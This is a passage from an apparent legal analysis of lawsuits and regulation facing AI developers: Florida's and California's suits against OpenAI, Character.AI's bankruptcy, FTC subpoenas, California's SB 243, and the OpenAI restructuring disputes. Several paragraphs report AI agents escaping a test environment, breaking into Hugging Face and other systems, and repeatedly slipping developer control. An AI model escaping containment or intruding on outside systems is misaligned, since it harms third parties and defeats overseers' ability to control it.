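Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, included some of the same deaths in a much broader case. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) brings ten counts against OpenAI, nine of which also name Sam Altman personally. Four counts rest on the state's consumer-protection act. The others include negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

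Florida objects to OpenAI's post that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and its description of safety as core to its mission. It also objects to advertisements that showed people using ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage their health, without mentioning that it makes mistakes, and to Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." Florida calls it deceptive for ChatGPT to refer to itself as "I" and to imitate emotion, and accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming to test its models adequately.

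A court would probably treat the remark about experts as sales talk. The line about teenagers is easier to challenge because it concerns a specific group and a parent might well rely on it. Of the three, the claim about testing is the closest to a broken safety promise.

To show that OpenAI knew better, Florida cites a series of internal warnings:

- OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, the promise that Hunt had wanted a court to enforce. The team allegedly got 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest chips.
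- Jan Leike, who led that team, told the board that the company was "going off the rails on its mission" and putting products and revenue first.
- In December 2022 Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them.
- In 2024 OpenAI allegedly cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch a day before Google's rival model, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee said that managers had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch."

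Many of these allegations come from a *New Yorker* article published in April 2026. Florida took others from testimony and documents made public in Musk's suit against OpenAI, so another plaintiff could use evidence from his case even though he lost. The warnings about GPT-4o matter most to the consumer claims, because Florida says Adam Raine and several other people named in the complaint used that model. Florida will still have to prove that more testing would have revealed the danger.

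Florida wants permanent injunctions against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The state says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

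OpenAI first tried to move the case to federal court, as it had in the *Walters* libel suit. It argued that the dispute was federal because Florida had cited the federal law on children's online privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). The federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, after about three months (Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026)).

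On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and end claims that misrepresent its safety. His motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. He also argues that OpenAI has in effect endorsed the request by asking for government limits on itself.

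OpenAI's spokesman told Axios that developing AI safely starts with what companies do themselves, and that it would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). No ruling on Florida's motion had been reported by early December.

Uthmeier is asking for something close to what Hunt wanted, but unlike Hunt he has standing. The requests about advertising and minors fit a consumer-protection case well. The request about new models is much less likely to succeed, because a county judge would have to use a Florida consumer statute to control research in California, partly because of break-ins whose reported victims were not Florida consumers. Like Hunt's proposed order, this one would restrain only OpenAI.

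### Did the suits make chatbots safer?

Character.AI and OpenAI both announced safety changes soon after families sued.

| Lawsuit | Change |
|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 22, 2024 | Within a day, it announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and stricter limits for minors |
| Two Texas families sue Character.AI, December 9, 2024 | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
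| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 26, 2025 | OpenAI publishes safety plans that day and releases parental controls on September 29 |
| More families sue Character.AI, September 2025 | On October 29, it says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

A company cannot build a safety feature in a day, so Character.AI must have started on its first changes before Garcia filed, though it may have known that a suit or a news story was coming. There is better evidence that a suit influenced OpenAI's parental controls. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly set a deadline for releasing the controls, and it met that deadline. The suit probably sped up the release, even if OpenAI would have added such controls eventually.

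Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors was the largest change and is the hardest to attribute to a lawsuit. The FTC had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies that September. California had passed a chatbot law two weeks before the announcement, and two senators had proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors the day before it. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but the lawsuits had helped attract the attention of both reporters and regulators.

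Companies also make changes without being sued. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued. No court supervises voluntary changes. Florida complains that OpenAI's parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company blamed its high costs as well as "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)).

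A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private suits against the company. Families with unpaid awards or settlements, or with unfinished cases, must file claims and are paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. Even if all creditors ranked equally, that would cover roughly 64 cents of each dollar owed, unless the company has other substantial assets. New awards to families would reduce that share.

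Families may do better against other defendants, because the halt normally protects only the bankrupt company. Families can usually continue their suits against Google, which can afford to pay, so Conway's decision to keep Google in the *Garcia* case is more valuable to later plaintiffs than it first seemed.

Bankruptcy law also lets governments keep seeking orders against unlawful conduct, but they generally cannot collect penalties outside the bankruptcy process. Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with the company's "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Forty-two of them later objected to a sale of users' chats. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but that other users' data will go with the platform.

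### Federal and multistate investigations

Government enforcers can demand documents before they sue. A group of state attorneys general began a joint investigation of OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *Scoop*, and CBS News also covered them in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month the agency sought testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

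The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. But marketing materials and incident records together are what its lawyers would need for a deception case, because the lawyers could then compare what each company told customers with what it knew.

Such investigations often end in a consent order, a settlement that the company must obey, usually for 20 years. An order can ban particular claims, require outside audits and make a company delete its models. In 2021 the FTC made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek heavy penalties from one that breaks an order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

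The FTC can also cancel its own orders. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. The resulting order banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. The two Republican commissioners dissented. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review earlier orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law.

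The order had lasted a year. The FTC could cancel it without going to court because the agency had issued it itself. Canceling a court order would have required a judge's permission. A new administration in Washington also cannot cancel a settlement between a company and a state, so the attorneys general's investigation offers some protection against changes in federal policy.

### California's law on companion chatbots

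California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on AI companions, on October 13, 2025. State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill three months after Garcia sued, citing her son's death. Garcia campaigned for it. She also testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, attaching her complaint and Character.AI's motion to dismiss as exhibits (Garcia, 2025). The lawsuit clearly helped the bill, though the deaths would have drawn attention even if nobody had sued. New York had already passed a narrower law on AI companions in May 2025.

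SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. Operators must also have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. For these users, they must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services.

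Garcia could not have won most of SB 243's requirements in court. The law has applied to every companion chatbot operator in California since January 2026, and the annual reports it requires will show how often users have suicidal crises, which no single lawsuit could establish.

The law still relies on lawsuits for much of its enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can seek an injunction and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Because plaintiffs must show an injury, Goldberg and Hansen's complaint about suits without harm largely doesn't apply. A family also doesn't have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product, because they can point to a specific duty that the operator ignored.

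SB 243 still allows minors to use companion chatbots. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other specified dangers. He said the bill might amount to a total ban on minors' use. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced its own nationwide restriction on minors.

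## Charitable-trust challenges to OpenAI's restructuring

Charity law can determine who controls an organisation and what it may do with its assets, which consumer-protection law rarely does. Among the largest AI developers, charity law applies only to OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded as a nonprofit in 2015. When OpenAI set out to become a more conventional company, campaigners complained to two attorneys general and Musk sued.

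### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

People give to a charity for its stated purpose, and the law holds the charity to that purpose. Lawyers call this duty a charitable trust. Directors can change the charity's methods, but they cannot use its assets for something else or let insiders profit from them. In a 1964 California case, most of the trustees of a college of osteopathy wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. The minority trustees sued, and the state's supreme court let their case go ahead.

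Unlike a family trust, a charity usually has no named beneficiaries who can sue if someone misuses its money, so the attorney general acts for the public. OpenAI is an extreme case, since the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware has authority because OpenAI incorporated there, and California because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

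Few people other than the attorney general can sue. California lets a charity's directors and officers do so, along with anyone who has a contractual or property interest in the assets. The attorney general can also authorise a private party, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. Donors normally give up control of their gifts, so a donor has to show that the gift came with enforceable conditions. These limits protect charities from repeated suits by strangers, but they leave the public dependent on the attorney general's willingness to act.

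### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, far too little to build the most capable models. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board kept control, and a cap limited what investors could earn, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept the company focused on its long-term mission. Six months later the board dismissed him, but he returned within days.

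In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself. The nonprofit would get shares in it and hire staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

### The campaign aimed at two attorneys general

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, legal scholars, AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees sent an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), to Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings.

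The letter starts from OpenAI's founding documents, which state its legal purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If such systems are coming, the letter argues, control over a company that may build them is worth more to the nonprofit's purpose than any sum it could spend on hospitals or schools, so no sale price for that control would be fair.

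The letter also warned the attorneys general that they would lose enforcement power. The nonprofit's directors owe the public a duty that the two offices can enforce. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. If they get the balance wrong, only shareholders can sue, and those shareholders would mostly want higher returns.

OpenAI's best answer was that a developer without enough capital cannot influence how AGI turns out. Its charter had long stated that it must be at the cutting edge to be effective. A need for capital explains why OpenAI would sell shares or lift the profit cap, but not why the nonprofit had to give up control, unless investors made that a condition of funding.

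OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. But ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions".

### The terms of October 2025

The two offices negotiated with OpenAI over the revised plan for the next several months. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both offices agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and owns about a quarter of it.

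| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit | The corporation's own board | The nonprofit, which appoints and can remove the corporation's board |
| Directors' priority | The mission | A balance between the mission and shareholders' returns | The mission alone on safety and security; a balance on other matters |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |

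California's terms are in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware set largely the same terms as conditions of its formal statement of no objection. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and see its information.

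OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, to have senior staff meet Bonta's office every quarter, and to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. These promises are much easier to enforce than voluntary safety pledges, because a San Francisco court will settle any dispute over the agreement and neither side can end it alone.

The agreement does not define "safety and security", which leaves room to argue about which decisions the mission alone must govern. The nonprofit can also give up the special shares that carry its control. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the agreement gives him no veto, so he would have to persuade a court to block the change.

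The Not for Private Gain campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring a "substantial improvement" on the original plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### How much did the campaign achieve?

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California labour, philanthropic and civic groups, says it was a driving force behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In its May 2025 announcement, OpenAI mentioned both its talks with the two offices and what it had heard from civic leaders.

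Both attorneys general appear to have begun investigating before the April 2025 letters. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, and Bonta's investigation began even earlier, by his account in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

OpenAI had other reasons to compromise. In March 2025 the judge in Musk's suit wrote that, if his gifts had created a trust, the balance of hardships would favour him in a dispute over its breach. Investors had reportedly made recent funding conditional on lifting the profit cap, so OpenAI needed a deal that the two attorneys general would accept quickly. The campaigners supplied detailed legal arguments and probably made it harder for the attorneys general to settle for less. But OpenAI had to take those arguments seriously because the attorneys general could use them in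 court.

### Has OpenAI kept to the terms?

A September 2026 update to Not for Private Gain (2026), written by staff of LASST and Encode, checked OpenAI's conduct against each of its promises. It found evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has used its power. Kolter had testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed other releases.

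Their main concern was a cyberattack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. The update rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

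The attack alone can't prove a breach of that rule, because directors who cared only about the mission could still have made a bad decision or known nothing about the test. An attorney general would need records of what the directors knew and considered. The update's point about staffing is easier to check. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

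OpenAI met one deadline about six weeks early when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9 as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

### Why the coalition wants the deal reopened

In May 2026, during Musk's trial, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit his agreement. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), evidence from the trial shows that OpenAI's leaders judged its structure partly by what they stood to gain. The coalition also says messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raise doubts about the board's independence. It wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and a review of whether the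 nonprofit's governance guards against conflicts of interest.

The coalition also suspects that OpenAI withheld important facts from Bonta. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out nothing material to his review. He also relied on the restructuring being financially fair to the nonprofit, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI hid something important, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer binds him. But after a year-and-a-half investigation, he may already have seen the evidence that became public in May 2026. Unwinding the deal would also be much harder than blocking it would have been, since investors have relied on it.

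California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than charity law, although it names the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the corporation. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

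Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and answering subpoenas with little more than public material. If that is true, the regular meetings OpenAI promised him in 2025 did not give him the information he needed. His choice of law is understandable, because a deception claim does not depend on what OpenAI's directors were thinking and unfair-competition law lets him seek civil penalties.

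### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, mostly before he left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, and Microsoft later became a defendant. His main claim was that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business for their own benefit.

Musk first had to show that he was entitled to sue. In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing. He could still sue over his own gifts if they had created a charitable trust. The judge had called that question a "toss-up" when she refused to halt the restructuring, a decision reported in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent the question to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*,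 Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit.

Standing also complicated the remedies. In January 2026 Musk asked for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, a strange request in a suit about saving a charity. Three weeks before the trial, he instead asked the court to return the defendants' gains to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 restructuring, and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising.

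In its reply brief, OpenAI (2026) argued that by seeking money for the nonprofit, Musk was again making a claim on its behalf, which the judge had already said he could not do. Under California law, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director, and Musk was none of these. OpenAI also argued that court supervision would displace the two attorneys general, who had reviewed the restructuring for over a year. OpenAI was therefore using the agreements that campaigners had helped to obtain as a defence against Musk.

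Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left two claims against OpenAI and its founders, one for breach of charitable trust and one for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. Musk accused Microsoft of aiding the breach with its $10 billion investment in 2023. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

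OpenAI replied that Musk's gifts had come with no conditions. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of the company himself, stopped donating when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers said that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Musk's conduct supported their account of his motives. The Ringer (2026) describes reports that he proposed a settlement two days before the trial and, when Brockman rebuffed him, warned that "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America". A selfish motive does not invalidate a legal claim, but it made Musk a poor representative of the public.

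#### A verdict about dates

The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the case ended over the statute of limitations, which gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed in August 2024, so his claim could survive only if the breach happened, or he first had reason to know of it, after August 2021. Musk pointed to Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the cap on profits, while OpenAI pointed to its creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

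On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she accepted its finding and said substantial evidence supported it. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

Musk dismissed the outcome as a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be untrue. Savitt's description overstates the verdict, because the jury rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged breach but did not decide whether his gifts had created a trust or whether anyone had breached it. A different plaintiff could still raise both questions.

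Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No decision had been reported by early December. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. Even if he won the appeal, he would probably need another trial to prove the breach.

#### What the case made public

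Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright, like Florida, turned to evidence from Musk's case. Musk's lawyers had obtained a journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. In one entry Brockman described setting up a for-profit company without Musk as "morally bankrupt". The copyright plaintiffs then demanded the journal too, and OpenAI called the demand a severe invasion of privacy, Law360 reported.

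Discovery also exposed possible conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* says Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, and cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director own shares. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Such dealings aren't necessarily improper, since a board can approve them if it knows about the conflict and the terms are fair. Charity regulators would want to know whether OpenAI's board approved them under those conditions.

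### Negotiation and trial compared

The attorneys general achieved far more than Musk did. They had clear authority, and they could negotiate before the restructuring took effect, while OpenAI still needed their cooperation. Jennings hired an investment bank to examine the deal, which few advocacy groups could afford to do. Together the two offices obtained continuing duties that a court could hardly have devised on its own, such as maintaining a safety committee with power over releases.

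The two offices negotiated in private, though, so the public saw the final terms but not the evidence behind them or the concessions the offices failed to get. Musk lost his case, but witnesses had to answer hostile questions in open court. Much of what outsiders know about whether the safety committee works comes from Kolter's testimony there.

A private party suing as a relator could combine the attorney general's authority with a plaintiff's willingness to go to trial. But the attorney general has to permit the suit, and an official who has just approved a deal has little reason to let someone else challenge it.

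### Legislation and ballot measures

In early 2025 California Assemblymember Diane Papan proposed AB 501, which would have stopped OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. That April she replaced the entire text with provisions about aircraft liens. Late in 2025 the mother of a former OpenAI researcher filed a proposed ballot initiative to create a state board that could review and reverse such restructurings. The initiative does not appear to have reached the November 2026 ballot.

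A statute could have set conditions for every AI charity in the state and required public hearings before any conversion. Without one, the outcome depended on what terms two elected officials thought they could get OpenAI to accept.

### Developers that were never charities

The charitable-trust theory covers nonprofit research groups such as the Allen Institute for AI, but not Google, Meta or other developers that began as businesses. Their shareholders invested for a return, so there is no charitable gift to protect.

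Charitable trust law also does not cover public benefit corporations, despite their name. Anthropic has been one since its founding in 2021. In Delaware, shareholders generally need to own at least 2 percent of the shares to sue to enforce the public purpose, and shareholders can vote to abandon that purpose.

Enforcing charitable commitments may also discourage founders from making them. OpenAI's founders accepted a stricter legal duty than their competitors did, and that duty exposed the company to years of investigation and litigation. People starting AI companies now have good reason not to set them up as charities.
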